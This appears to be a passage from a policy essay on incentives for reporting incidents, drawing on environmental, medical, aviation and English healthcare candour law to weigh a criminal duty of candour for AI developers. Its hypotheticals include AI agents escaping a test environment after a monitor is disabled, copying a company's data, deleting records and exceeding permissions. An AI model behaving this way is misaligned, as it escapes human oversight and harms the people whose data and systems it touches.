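The best test of the model is the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy. Since 1995 the EPA has reduced or waived penalties for facilities that promptly disclose violations, correct them and take steps to prevent more. It also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer these cases for criminal prosecution. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, count nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

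In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), the same two researchers found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection, an enforcement action or a warning of extra scrutiny, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both results fit the model, since inspections raise the expected chance of exposure and immunity reduces the legal risk of reporting. Another analysis of the same policy found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure, so the first result isn't settled. Inspectors also don't choose facilities at random. If they target the worst ones, those facilities may disclose more partly because they have more to disclose.

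The disclosed violations were often minor. The National Law Review reports that organisations have disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities since the policy began, and that about 55% of the violations fell under a law that mainly requires companies to tell the authorities which chemicals they store and release. Toffel and Short cite Pfaff and Sanchirico, who suggested that companies do not use the policy for significant violations because it is a "bad deal" for them. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious actual harm. So the EPA's experience is decent evidence that inspections and leniency can get companies to report paperwork failures, but much weaker evidence about whether a developer would report the theft of its most valuable model.

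Evidence from accounting is less favourable to punishment. Pfarrer et al. studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, of which 170 voluntarily corrected their past earnings figures. Companies were more likely to do this in response to informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely to do it in response to formal regulatory sanctions. One possible reason is that sanctions for false accounts also fall on companies that admit to publishing them. In the model's terms, a harsher regulator can raise R as well as F. A legislature that increased the penalties for both AI incidents and hiding them could end up with fewer reports.

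### Chinese officials and the deaths they counted

In 2004 China's central government began setting each province annual ceilings on accidental deaths in categories such as traffic and industrial accidents. Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling risked losing promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, 2017) compares the reported deaths with the ceilings.

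In every category, there was a sharp break at the ceiling, with many totals just below it and few just above. Officials probably manipulated some of the figures. Preventing accidents would also have lowered the totals, but officials could hardly control accidents precisely enough to stop just short of the limit. If a province's ceiling was 500, its officials risked very little by reporting the 490th death, but could lose a promotion if they reported the 501st.

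In 2006, China made it a crime to delay a rescue by failing to report a safety accident or by misreporting it. That probably did little to deter officials from moving a death into another category or into the following year, since this happened long after any rescue. Fisman and Wang also found that deaths fell more in provinces that gave their city officials safety incentives, so the programme may have saved lives as well as distorted the count. Some of that larger fall could be manipulation, because the incentives also gave officials a reason to falsify the figures.

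An AI law could create a similar cliff. If a developer had to suspend a model after its fifth serious incident in a year, reporting the fifth incident would harm the developer far more than reporting the fourth, and it would try hard to justify classifying the fifth as minor. If the consequences grew gradually, the developer would have less reason to cheat on any particular report.

### Does honesty raise legal costs?

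Lawyers often advise silence because they expect disclosure to lead to lawsuits. If they overestimate that risk, better information could persuade their clients to report without a new penalty. Hospitals have tested this idea for more than two decades.

In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), by Allen Kachalia and colleagues, compares claims before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Average monthly liability costs fell by about 59%. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so the programme may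 not have caused all of the decline.

Kachalia and another team later studied similar programmes at four Massachusetts hospitals, this time using other hospitals for comparison. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2018) reported more favourable trends in new claims and legal defence costs at some of the hospitals. Most other measures did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of the four. These results are less impressive than Michigan's but probably closer to what an ordinary organisation should expect.

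Laws that only protect apologies have done less well. Most American states stop patients from using a doctor's expression of sympathy, and sometimes an admission of fault, as evidence in court. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), by Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi, examined claims against doctors in one speciality nationwide and found that these laws had no substantial effect on surgeons. Among doctors who didn't regularly operate, the laws increased the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. The researchers suspect that apologies alerted some patients to errors they would not otherwise have noticed. But an earlier study, Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu's *Does Sorry Work?* (2011), found that the laws sped up settlements and reduced payments for the more serious injuries.

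The difference between Michigan and the apology laws makes sense, because Michigan combined disclosure with an investigation and an offer of money, while the laws only protected certain words. So a developer may well avoid a lawsuit if it tells a customer "our agent deleted your records, here is how it happened, and we will pay to restore them", whereas an email that only expresses sympathy might prompt one.

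Developers also have more reason to stay silent when the victim doesn't know about the harm. In *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (2007), David Studdert and colleagues modelled routine disclosure of injuries by hospitals. They concluded that claims would probably increase, because most injured patients never sue and some would do so once they learned the truth. AI incidents can be even harder for victims to spot. A company whose data an AI agent copied may never find out unless the developer admits it, so that developer prevents a lawsuit by staying silent. A near miss leaves no victim who could sue, and reporting it confidentially to a regulator should add little legal cost.

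Kierans and colleagues make a more optimistic case for AI developers. They argue that because American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, a developer can use records of its risk management to defend itself. This is plausible for a careful developer, but a careless one would be creating evidence against itself. Developers often won't know whether they have been careful enough until something goes wrong.

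### Reputation, ethics and repeated dealings

Reporting can harm individuals as well as companies. Today's General Counsel's *Moral* (2019) describes research on investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, between 2002 and 2005. When companies disclosed an investigation, their share prices fell and they often fired their chief executives, even if they were cleared. A chief executive who knows this has a personal reason to keep quiet, even if disclosure would be better for the company in the long run.

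Damage to a developer's reputation can also deter concealment. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million, and a cover-up has a 10% chance of being exposed. If an exposed cover-up would drive away $200 million of business that the incident alone would not, the legal penalty would need to be only $250 million to deter concealment. It is hard to know how large this effect is for AI developers, since customers may have few good alternatives and may quickly forget incidents that didn't affect them.

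Many people also report because they think they should. People who would be ashamed to hide an incident feel that shame even if nobody finds out, so a low chance of exposure doesn't weaken it as it weakens the threat of a fine. In *Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) argue that laws deter partly by expressing condemnation and that corporate liability is vital to this effect, but that neither condemnation nor formal sanctions work unless governments reliably detect misconduct. A criminal offence that prosecutors never used might therefore add little deterrence of either kind.

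A small fine can even weaken people's sense of moral duty. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for a service. Executives at a large AI company might see a $1 million fine the same way. A criminal conviction is harder to treat as a price, which is one of the better arguments for using criminal law here. But hiding a security breach is very different from collecting a child late, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over.

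The basic model also treats each incident as a single decision, but a developer will deal with the same regulator for years. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that environmental regulators reduced their scrutiny of companies that had disclosed their own violations. Those companies went on to improve their compliance, so the regulators' trust seems to have been justified. If an honest record saved an AI developer $20 million in future inspections and delays, the net cost of a $50 million report would fall to $30 million, and the penalty needed at a 10% chance of exposure would fall from $450 million to $270 million. For now the saving would be much smaller, because AI regulators carry out few inspections that an honest record could help a developer avoid.

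## Whether fear of punishment stops staff from speaking up

A developer's managers know mostly what their engineers tell them. If a criminal duty of candour made engineers say less, the company could report everything its managers knew and the authorities would still learn less than before. Calculations about fines and exposure leave out this effect because they treat a developer as a single person who knows about an incident and decides whether to report it.

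Safety specialists in medicine and aviation have worried about this for decades. Their argument has four steps:

1. Organisations learn from what their staff tell them.
2. Staff say less when they fear punishment.
3. Criminal law increases that fear.
4. So a criminal duty of candour reduces learning.

The conclusion holds only if the fear has a fairly large effect. In the earlier invented example, staff told their managers about 150 incidents, and a criminal penalty raised the number the organisation reported from 90 to 135. If fear of the penalty also meant that staff told managers about only 100 incidents, the organisation, still reporting nine in ten of them, would report 90 again.

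### Learning from what staff say

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director of Denmark's aviation regulator, recounts how the crash led to the first American system for reporting aviation incidents.

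Soon after Denmark's reporting system began in 2001, analysts noticed many reports of aircraft that had strayed onto runways or nearly done so. They traced the problem mainly to leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout, and the regulator ran a safety campaign. In Christensen's figures, such events involving private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Pilots might have stopped reporting them, though the system as a whole still averaged about 3,700 reports a year.

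Reports don't help if nobody acts on them. When the European Commission evaluated the EU's aviation reporting law, 23 of 25 industry representatives at a workshop said it was unclear what happened to their reports after submission. National authorities complained that collecting and processing the reports left little time to analyse them (*Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*, 2021).

An AI developer's logs can show what an agent did, but they can't show why an engineer switched off a monitor or that her whole team does so whenever a deadline is close.

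### When fear reduces reporting

Denmark also had one of the clearest measured falls in reporting, without a prosecution. In 1997 its freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of pilots' reports. Airlines protested, and the accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998, according to Christensen, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

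SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation reference, describes concern in 2000 that Danish air traffic controllers were not reporting aircraft that flew too close together. The controllers were reluctant to report because they feared punishment, particularly when they were partly at fault.

Fear of punishment can also make staff report more. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a review of research on drug errors, links punitive hospitals to poor reporting and learning, but it also describes nurses who reported more errors to protect themselves. This makes sense if a nurse thinks that someone else will find the mistake, or that her employer will punish her more for hiding it. Supporters of a criminal duty want to create this kind of fear. But a frightened nurse may write her report mainly to defend herself,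 which makes it less useful.

### The prosecution of Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Jack Adcock, aged six, died of sepsis in a Leicester hospital in 2011. In 2015 a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor who had treated him, of gross negligence manslaughter. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018, overturning a tribunal's decision to suspend her. The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision in August.

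Many doctors were alarmed by reports that expert witnesses at Bawa-Garba's trial had drawn on her reflections, the notes doctors write about their own mistakes as part of their training. In Pulse's *Over half of GPs change or stop reflections following Bawa-Garba case*, 52% of 682 family doctors said they had stopped writing such notes or changed them. The magazine recruited respondents through its website and newsletter, so they may have been unusually worried.

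One of the doctors, Mark Howell, said he would now record, for example, that he had sent a child home with a suspected viral infection and that a hospital had then found a urinary infection. He would leave out the date and the child's age so that nobody could identify the case. The note might still help him learn, but an investigator could not connect it to a patient. An engineer could similarly write "an agent exceeded its permissions during a test" without naming the test.

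Other surveys had less dramatic results. One survey of 474 doctors, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains, compared replies from before the High Court decision, between that decision and the appeal ruling, and after the appeal. Confidence in the GMC fell in the middle period and then mostly recovered. The doctors' stated intention to write reflections or raise concerns did not change, though the survey could have missed a small change because different doctors replied in each period.

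In a 2018 British Medical Association survey of about 8,000 doctors, only a quarter were happy to record reflections, according to Pulse's *Half of doctors fear facing blame for errors due to system failings*. But The Independent reports that only 10% of the doctors surveyed that year lacked the confidence to raise concerns about patient care, compared with 26% in 2024. If the Bawa-Garba case were the main reason doctors lacked confidence, the figure should probably have been higher in 2018, when the case was in the news. Even so, one trainee in *'I feel many of my reflections are forced'*, which covers trainee family doctors who qualified abroad, was still citing the case as a reason to edit what they wrote.

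All these surveys record attitudes or what doctors said they did, and none counts incident reports. A doctor who writes vaguer training notes may still report incidents as before.

According to NHS England's *Williams Review into Gross Negligence Manslaughter in Healthcare* (2019), a government panel found that fear of prosecution and regulatory action "inhibits openness". Norman Williams, who had co-written the earlier review of candour, led the panel. It took written evidence from more than 120 people and organisations and heard from 45 in person. Their evidence is testimony from people close to the problem, but it doesn't show how many incidents went unreported.

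Prosecution was rare. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018), the panel counted 47 healthcare professionals prosecuted for this crime since 1994, of whom 23 were convicted, with four cases later overturned. Regulators oversee about 1.5 million health and care professionals. Investigations were more common, but of the 151 suspected cases prosecutors had considered since 2013, only seven had led to a prosecution. So a government probably can't reassure AI engineers just by telling them that prosecutors will rarely use a new offence.

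### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to a drug cabinet for the sedative Versed. She typed "VE", but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She overrode the cabinet's restrictions, searched for "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She gave it to the patient, who died.

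Vaught, a nurse, reported her mistake promptly, and the hospital fired her eight days later. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and a judge gave her three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital. According to *RaDonda Vaught Versed versus vecuronium*, an article by the drug-information company RxToolkit, the hospital broke the law by not reporting the error to state or federal officials, who heard about it from an anonymous whistleblower.

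Critics of criminal law can cite this case because the nurse told the truth and went on trial. The hospital, however, stayed silent, and supporters of a criminal duty of candour can argue that a failure-to-report offence for organisations would have covered that silence. Other hospitals benefited once the facts became public. *A failure in the medication delivery system* describes how Henry Ford Health, another American hospital group, used the case to improve its own handling of drugs.

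Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses at one hospital shortly after the conviction. The nurses thought the publicity might discourage people from reporting errors promptly. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if the nurses had kept quiet. The interviews explain well why a nurse might stay silent, but the sample is too small to estimate how many did.

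Pennsylvania has actual counts of incident reports, because its hospitals must report even incidents that cause no serious harm. Reports there fell 11%, from 288,882 in 2021 (Kepner and Jones, *Patient safety trends in 2021*, 2022) to 256,679 in 2022 (*Patient safety trends in 2022*, 2023), as would be expected if the conviction in March 2022 had frightened nurses across the country.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the fall in reports to the verdict. Kepner calculates that hospitals made 5.4% fewer reports per patient day in 2022 than in 2021, but this was the third annual fall in a row. In the same year, the rate at outpatient surgical centres, where nurses had presumably also heard of the Vaught case, was the highest since 2012. The total number of reports recovered to 287,997 in 2023 (Kepner and Jones, 2024, *Patient Safety Trends in 2023*) and reached 326,672 in 2025 (Kepner and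 Jones, 2026, *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*). Kepner and Jones caution that changes from year to year may come from differences in how hospitals report.

Two hospital groups in other states, Cleveland Clinic and Hackensack Meridian Health, said that staff reported more errors in the year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction. In Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*, a Hackensack manager attributed the increase there partly to the easing of the pandemic, which had left staff little time for forms. Hackensack had also made reporting easier and begun rewarding staff who reported problems early.

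So the conviction does not seem to have caused a large, lasting fall in total reporting. It may still have discouraged the reports that matter most, those of serious harm. About 96% of Pennsylvania's reports concern incidents without serious harm, so a few nurses could have hidden fatal mistakes without visibly changing the total.

These figures give a rough idea of how fear might affect the invented example. If staff told managers about 11% fewer incidents, as in Pennsylvania's worst year, the organisation would hear of 133 and report 120, still more than the original 90. If they told managers about half as many, as in Denmark, it would hear of 75 and report about 68, so the penalty would do more harm than good. The Danish fall followed forced publicity, which suggests that legislators should worry at least as much about who can read a report as about the punishment for withholding one.

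### Punishing concealment instead of mistakes

Prosecutors charged Bawa-Garba and Vaught with causing harm, not with hiding it. Supporters of a criminal duty of candour can therefore reply that engineers would risk punishment only for hiding a mistake, so those who reported theirs would have nothing to fear.

The reply relies on just culture, a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness and concealment. The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He thought that staff would report mistakes only if they trusted their organisation, and that a promise never to punish anyone would not be credible. His substitution test is whether a comparable colleague might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual will probably not prevent a repeat.

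David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, turned this into a procedure for managers. They should console someone who slips, coach someone who has drifted into a risky habit without seeing the danger, and punish someone who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk. Suppose an AI engineer disables a monitor because it keeps crashing an overnight test, and an agent then escapes. If everyone on her team does this, Marx would have the manager coach her and fix the monitor, but a prosecutor who has seen the damage might call the same act reckless.

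Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that this disagreement is unavoidable. People decide whether an act was acceptable after they know how it turned out, so he thinks who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable acts matters more than where it is. Staff may accept the judgement of colleagues who know the work and reject the same judgement from a prosecutor.

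Punishing only concealment avoids some of this difficulty, because it is easier to judge whether someone reported than whether they were careless. But one report can reveal both carelessness and concealment. Suppose the engineer notices the escape on Monday, panics, and tells her manager on Friday. To be honest, she must say that she disabled the monitor and stayed silent for four days. If the law makes individual concealment a crime, she has to confess to a crime in order to report, and the longer she waits, the more she has to confess.

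Her account may also incriminate her employer. If the law treats the company as having known about the incident on Monday because she did, the company has already missed New York's 72-hour deadline. A manager might then ask her to write that she "confirmed" the escape on Friday. Legislators could reduce both problems by starting the company's deadline when a responsible manager learns of the incident, and by waiving most of the penalty when a company voluntarily reports late. The later start would reward managers who avoid being told, so legislators would also need to require staff to report incidents to managers quickly.

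### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation regulators have spent decades trying to make this distinction believable. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in the 1970s, keeps reports away from the regulator that punishes pilots, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude can report it to the space agency NASA, which "serves as a third party", according to the FAA circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else can also report.

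A pilot must file a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it (AOPA's *NASA ASRS reports*). NASA removes her identifying details and sends her a dated slip. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still find that she broke the rules, but it waives the fine or licence suspension once she shows the slip. Shackelford's *FAA updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's article, lists deliberate violations, criminal offences and accidents among the exclusions. The waiver also doesn't cover a pilot whose conduct shows she isn't competent to fly, or who committed another violation in the previous five years.

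Reporting to the scheme has little downside for a pilot and protects her if the FAA finds out about her mistake. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that pilots often file for this reason. They probably report a larger share of the mistakes that they expect radar to catch, but their reports can still explain why they made those mistakes, which radar data can't show.

Unlike the voluntary American scheme, Denmark's 2001 law requires pilots, controllers and others to report certain events, and they can be fined if they don't. Someone who reports within 72 hours generally has immunity from prosecution and discipline. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. According to SKYbrary, this is the only Danish law that guarantees immunity for an otherwise punishable act. The law also makes it an offence to disclose a confidential report,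 which addresses the problem that halved reporting in the 1990s.

The law also gives people involved in the same event a reason to report before someone else does. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is still protected as long as she reports it too. At Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control company, only the incident investigators, who generally still work as controllers, see the reporter's name. They may give it to management only if the case involves gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about the person's competence.

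In the first two years of Denmark's law, reports from pilots rose by more than 75%, and the regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, including many air traffic events that nobody had previously reported (Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003)). Some of the rise was probably a recovery from an earlier fall. If pilots' reports were still at half their 1996 level just before the law, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of that level. Denmark introduced the duty to report, the immunity, the confidentiality and clear lists of reportable events together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

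The EU's Regulation 376/2014 extended a similar mixture of duties and protections to all member states. Organisations and many aviation workers must report listed events, normally within 72 hours, and countries must set penalties for breaking the rules. Employers may not punish people for what they report, and states may not prosecute them for it, unless the person reporting acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Annual reports in the central European database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. This was more than the European Commission had forecast without the law, even allowing for growing air traffic.

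Reports rose even though many governments neglected the protections. Eleven states had failed to appoint the body meant to enforce just culture, and only seven had any arrangement with their judicial authorities about using safety reports. At an industry workshop, 4 of 31 participants knew that their country had such a body. Staff may care more about how their own employer treats them than about who would settle a dispute. The legal duty may also explain most of the increase.

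### Protected evidence in English healthcare

The Health and Care Act 2022 created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which looks for the causes of harm to patients in England without assigning blame. With some exceptions, its staff may not disclose what witnesses tell them, and they commit an offence if they do so knowingly. They can also compel people to answer questions. It is a crime to refuse without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information.

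This protection covers evidence given to the investigators. The hospital's original records remain available to others, so police can still use them to build a case. Families can find this frustrating because a nurse may have explained what happened in an interview they may never read. The High Court can order disclosure if it decides justice requires it.

In 2025 the UK government accepted a recommendation to move its patient safety investigators into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The United States avoided this combination in aviation by having NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collect pilots' safety reports. Even if the law keeps the two functions separate within the Commission, a nurse may doubt that the evidence she gives investigators will be kept from prosecutors.

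The Danish, European and English laws are some evidence that people will sometimes speak openly when the law compels them to. But all three protect the person who speaks, so they provide no evidence that a government could get the same reports if it punished silence with prison and left out that protection.

### What would be different at an AI developer

Confidentiality is harder to provide in a small team. The European Commission found that colleagues could sometimes work out who was involved in an aviation report from the circumstances, especially in small organisations. At an AI developer, perhaps four people know how a particular test environment works. A report that explains how an agent escaped from it will identify them even without their names, so a ban on retaliation would probably protect them better than anonymity.

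A skilled AI engineer can usually change employers more easily than a pilot can find another career, which should make her less afraid of dismissal. But she may leave without telling anyone what went wrong. She may also have signed a confidentiality agreement, or hold shares she doesn't want to risk. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under the company's exit agreements if they criticised it. A reporting law would have to override such terms, as whistleblower protection laws already do in part.

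The FAA waives licence suspensions for some pilots who report incidents, but a regulator can't offer AI engineers the same protection because they aren't licensed. It could promise not to prosecute engineers for what they report, but few currently expect prosecution. They have more reason to worry about losing a job or a promotion. If a new offence applied to individual engineers, they would start to fear prosecution, and the government would then have to promise them immunity to remove that fear. Limiting the offence to the company and its senior managers would create much less of it.

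Software companies have their own version of just culture. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw described how engineers at the online marketplace Etsy could describe their mistakes in detail without fear of punishment. Many software teams now write such accounts after a failure and share them widely. If prosecutors could use these accounts to prove that a company hid an incident, the company's lawyers would want to review them before they were shared. The lawyers might restrict who could read them, or move the whole investigation under legal privilege. Engineers on other teams would then miss the warning, even if the regulator received an accurate report.

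To limit this fear, a law could require companies to report the facts and preserve the logs, but bar prosecutors from using an engineer's post-mortem against her. Letting companies share technical findings with one another without this counting as an admission of guilt would also help. The American state laws on AI incidents exempt reports from public-records requests, but they don't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

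Recent proposals for AI mostly favour keeping learning separate from punishment. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers may need one system for each purpose, and cite an earlier proposal for voluntary reporting modelled on the FAA's. They also note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, which suggests that model trainers, security staff and customers' engineers might each need their own channel. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes legal safe harbours for outside researchers who find flaws in AI systems and report them responsibly. These researchers face different risks from employees who know about a model's internal failures.

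Denmark's law suggests a way to protect those employees. An engineer who reported an incident to an independent body within 72 hours of noticing it would be safe from prosecution and dismissal for her own honest mistakes. If a colleague reported first, she could still protect herself by reporting too. This would work even in a team of four where everyone knows who wrote what, because each member would worry that another would report the incident.

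It is harder to decide whether the engineer's report should also protect her employer. If it did, a company that had lost control of a model could ask a junior engineer to file a report and then claim immunity. If it did not, and prosecutors could use her report against the company, her managers would have a strong reason to discourage her from filing. One compromise is to keep the report out of court but let investigators use it to find the company's logs. The company could still be convicted on those logs, though, and an engineer who knows this may fear that her managers would work out who had led investigators to them.

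## What the statutory duty changed in English healthcare

England's duty of candour for healthcare providers carries criminal penalties and gives providers no immunity for admitting what went wrong. According to Local Government Lawyer's *DHSC issues call for evidence as part of review of statutory duty*, the duty has applied to NHS trusts since November 2014 and to other health and social care providers since April 2015. It is a test of what punishment can achieve without the protections that aviation offers, but a much weaker one than it looks because the authorities have rarely enforced it.

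### What Francis and Berwick each wanted

The Francis inquiry and the Berwick review, both published in 2013, disagreed more about what the law should require of ordinary staff than about lying.

Francis wanted the duty to bind doctors and nurses as well as the organisations that employed them. According to Bevan Brittan, his proposed crime would have covered any registered doctor, nurse, allied health professional or director who obstructed the duty or lied to a regulator. The statement had to be dishonest, and in the wording that HSJ quotes, the speaker also had to know or believe that the regulator was likely to rely on it. A nurse who filled in a form wrongly by accident would not have committed the crime.

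The National Advisory Group's *Berwick Report* opposed a legal duty on healthcare workers to report their suspicions to their employers, because professional codes already covered this. It also rejected automatic disclosure of every error or near miss, warning of "defensive documentation" and paperwork that would distract staff from patients. But it recommended that hospitals tell patients about serious incidents and answer any questions they asked, and it called for research into how best to disclose.

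Berwick's group was much tougher on leaders, recommending penalties for those who deliberately withheld information or gave misleading information. Its proposed offence for organisations would have covered withholding relevant information from a regulator, an inspector or a coroner, which is close to what the Mid Staffordshire lawyers did with Phair's report. But the group observed that a lack of sanctions had not been the main problem at Mid Staffordshire, since regulators already had strong powers and needed to use them properly.

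The government adopted parts of both reviews. The Department of Health's *Hard Truths* (2014) announced a statutory duty on providers, a professional duty on individuals through their codes, and a new offence of supplying or publishing legally required information that is false. *Government response to the Francis report*, a paper by the HCPC, which regulates several health professions, confirms that ministers chose not to place the statutory duty directly on individuals. As a result, failing to tell patients became a crime, although Berwick's group had not requested this. The government did not create the general crime the group had requested, that of withholding information from regulators and coroners.

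Ministers also planned to consult on a penalty potentially far larger than the £2,500 maximum fine under Regulation 20 as enacted. NHS trusts pool the cost of compensation, so a trust that injures a patient does not normally pay the whole bill. Under the proposal, a trust that had not been open about an incident might have had to repay some or all of the compensation. If the patient received £3 million, the trust could have had to repay that full amount. Dalton and Williams, whose review was hosted by the Royal College of Surgeons of England, expected damage to a provider's reputation to be a stronger force than changes to its liability cover, and wanted sanctions aimed at reputation.

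### About £33,000 in fines

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the health and care inspectorate, enforces the duty. It can prosecute a provider or offer it a fixed penalty instead. It first used these criminal powers on 17 January 2019, more than four years after the duty began (Browne Jacobson, *The Hardest Word*, 2019).

The penalty went to Bradford Teaching Hospitals. A baby had arrived at its infirmary in July 2016, and the hospital recorded the delays in his diagnosis as a notifiable incident but did not tell his family or apologise until October. Mills & Reeve put the fine at £1,250. According to UK Inquest Law Blog's *The Duty of Candour shows its teeth*, the hospital had apparently found the breach and reported it to the CQC itself, and had begun to teach its staff about the duty. The first provider penalised for a lack of candour therefore seems to have been one that reported itself.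 Although the fine was tiny, a cautious lawyer at another provider could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it was safer not to report a breach.

In October 2019 Royal Cornwall Hospitals paid £16,250 for 13 breaches, again £1,250 for each. Two years later the Care Quality Commission issued West Suffolk two more £1,250 penalties over a patient who had died after complications in childbirth (*West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust fined for failures in complying with duty*, 2021). HCR Law's *Duty of candour* reports 17 penalties worth £21,250 from 2019 to 2022, based on a freedom of information request. These three trusts received 16 of the 17.

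The government gave Parliament a different count. The answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024) lists three penalties in 2021, one in 2022 and none in any other year from 2014 to 2023, so it omits Bradford and Royal Cornwall. Adding their 14 penalties would raise the total from four to 18, one more than HCR Law's total.

Prosecutions are rarer still. A ministerial answer from December 2024, in Parallel Parliament's *Health Services* (2024), lists five successful ones. About Manchester's *Manchester care provider fined after failure of duty of care to patient* describes a sixth, which probably finished later.

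| Provider | What it failed to disclose properly | Fine for the candour breach |
|---|---|---|
| University Hospitals Plymouth, 2020 | What happened in a procedure before a 91-year-old woman died | £1,600 |
| Spire Healthcare, 2021 | Failures in surgery on four patients in Leeds | £5,000 |
| Premiere Care (Southern), 2022 | How a resident came to fall from the roof of a care home | £3,300 |
| DM Care, 2023 | Not stated in the ministerial answer | None, but £120,000 for unsafe care |
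| Claremont Care Services, 2024 | The events leading to a resident's death after repeated falls | £800, plus £24,000 for unsafe care |
| Yorklea, after the list of December 2024 | A pressure sore that worsened until the bone was visible | £1,125 |

These candour fines add up to £11,825. The fixed penalties bring the known total to about £33,000 in more than a decade. By comparison, a court ordered one hospital trust to pay about 50 times as much for unsafe maternity care (Care Quality Commission, *CQC prosecutes Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust after it failed to provide*, 2025). The CQC updates its published spreadsheet of cases monthly, so the total may have grown a little.

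In the Claremont case, the fine for unsafe care was 30 times the fine for lack of candour. John Bowles, a 75-year-old on blood-thinning drugs, fell repeatedly at a care home in Worthing, and staff did not get him emergency treatment after several head injuries. He died of one in February 2020. According to the Care Quality Commission, the company pleaded guilty both to unsafe care and to failing to inform his family and apologise to them soon enough.

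Legal costs were usually larger than the fine. The Care Quality Commission (CQC, 2020) reported that Plymouth's bill was £12,565, of which £10,845 was costs. The total was £20,104 in the Spire case, which the law firm Stephensons describes as reportedly the first against an independent hospital. The care home company in Margate had to pay £11,371, mostly in costs to the CQC. Browne Jacobson points out that the courts' fines for candour breaches were no higher than the CQC could have imposed with penalty notices.

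To gauge the deterrent, suppose that English providers had 10,000 notifiable incidents a year and handled 5% of them unlawfully. These numbers are invented and probably low. Over ten years there would have been 5,000 breaches and 23 known penalties and prosecutions, or about one for every 200 breaches. Even if all 23 had led to the maximum fine of £2,500, the expected fine per breach would have been less than £12.

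Providers risk more than fines. HCR Law warn that a lack of candour can lower a provider's inspection rating, and the CQC can attach conditions to a registration or cancel it. Local newspapers also cover convictions. A hospital's board may care about all of these more than about £2,500, so £12 is too low an estimate of the deterrent, though the true figure still isn't high.

### Why there were so few cases

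Difficulty of proof does not explain the small number of candour prosecutions. Regulation 20 requires no proof of intent, and almost every provider the CQC prosecutes, for any offence, pleads guilty. Gordons Partnership's *CQC Prosecution* counts 114 prosecutions up to May 2025, with four not guilty pleas and one acquittal. Most concerned unsafe care or unregistered services. In *The rise or fall of Care Quality Commission prosecutions* (2025), Gemma Nicholas, a lawyer who defends care providers, counts 163, perhaps because she treats cases with several charges or defendants differently. On either count, only 3% to 5% concerned candour.

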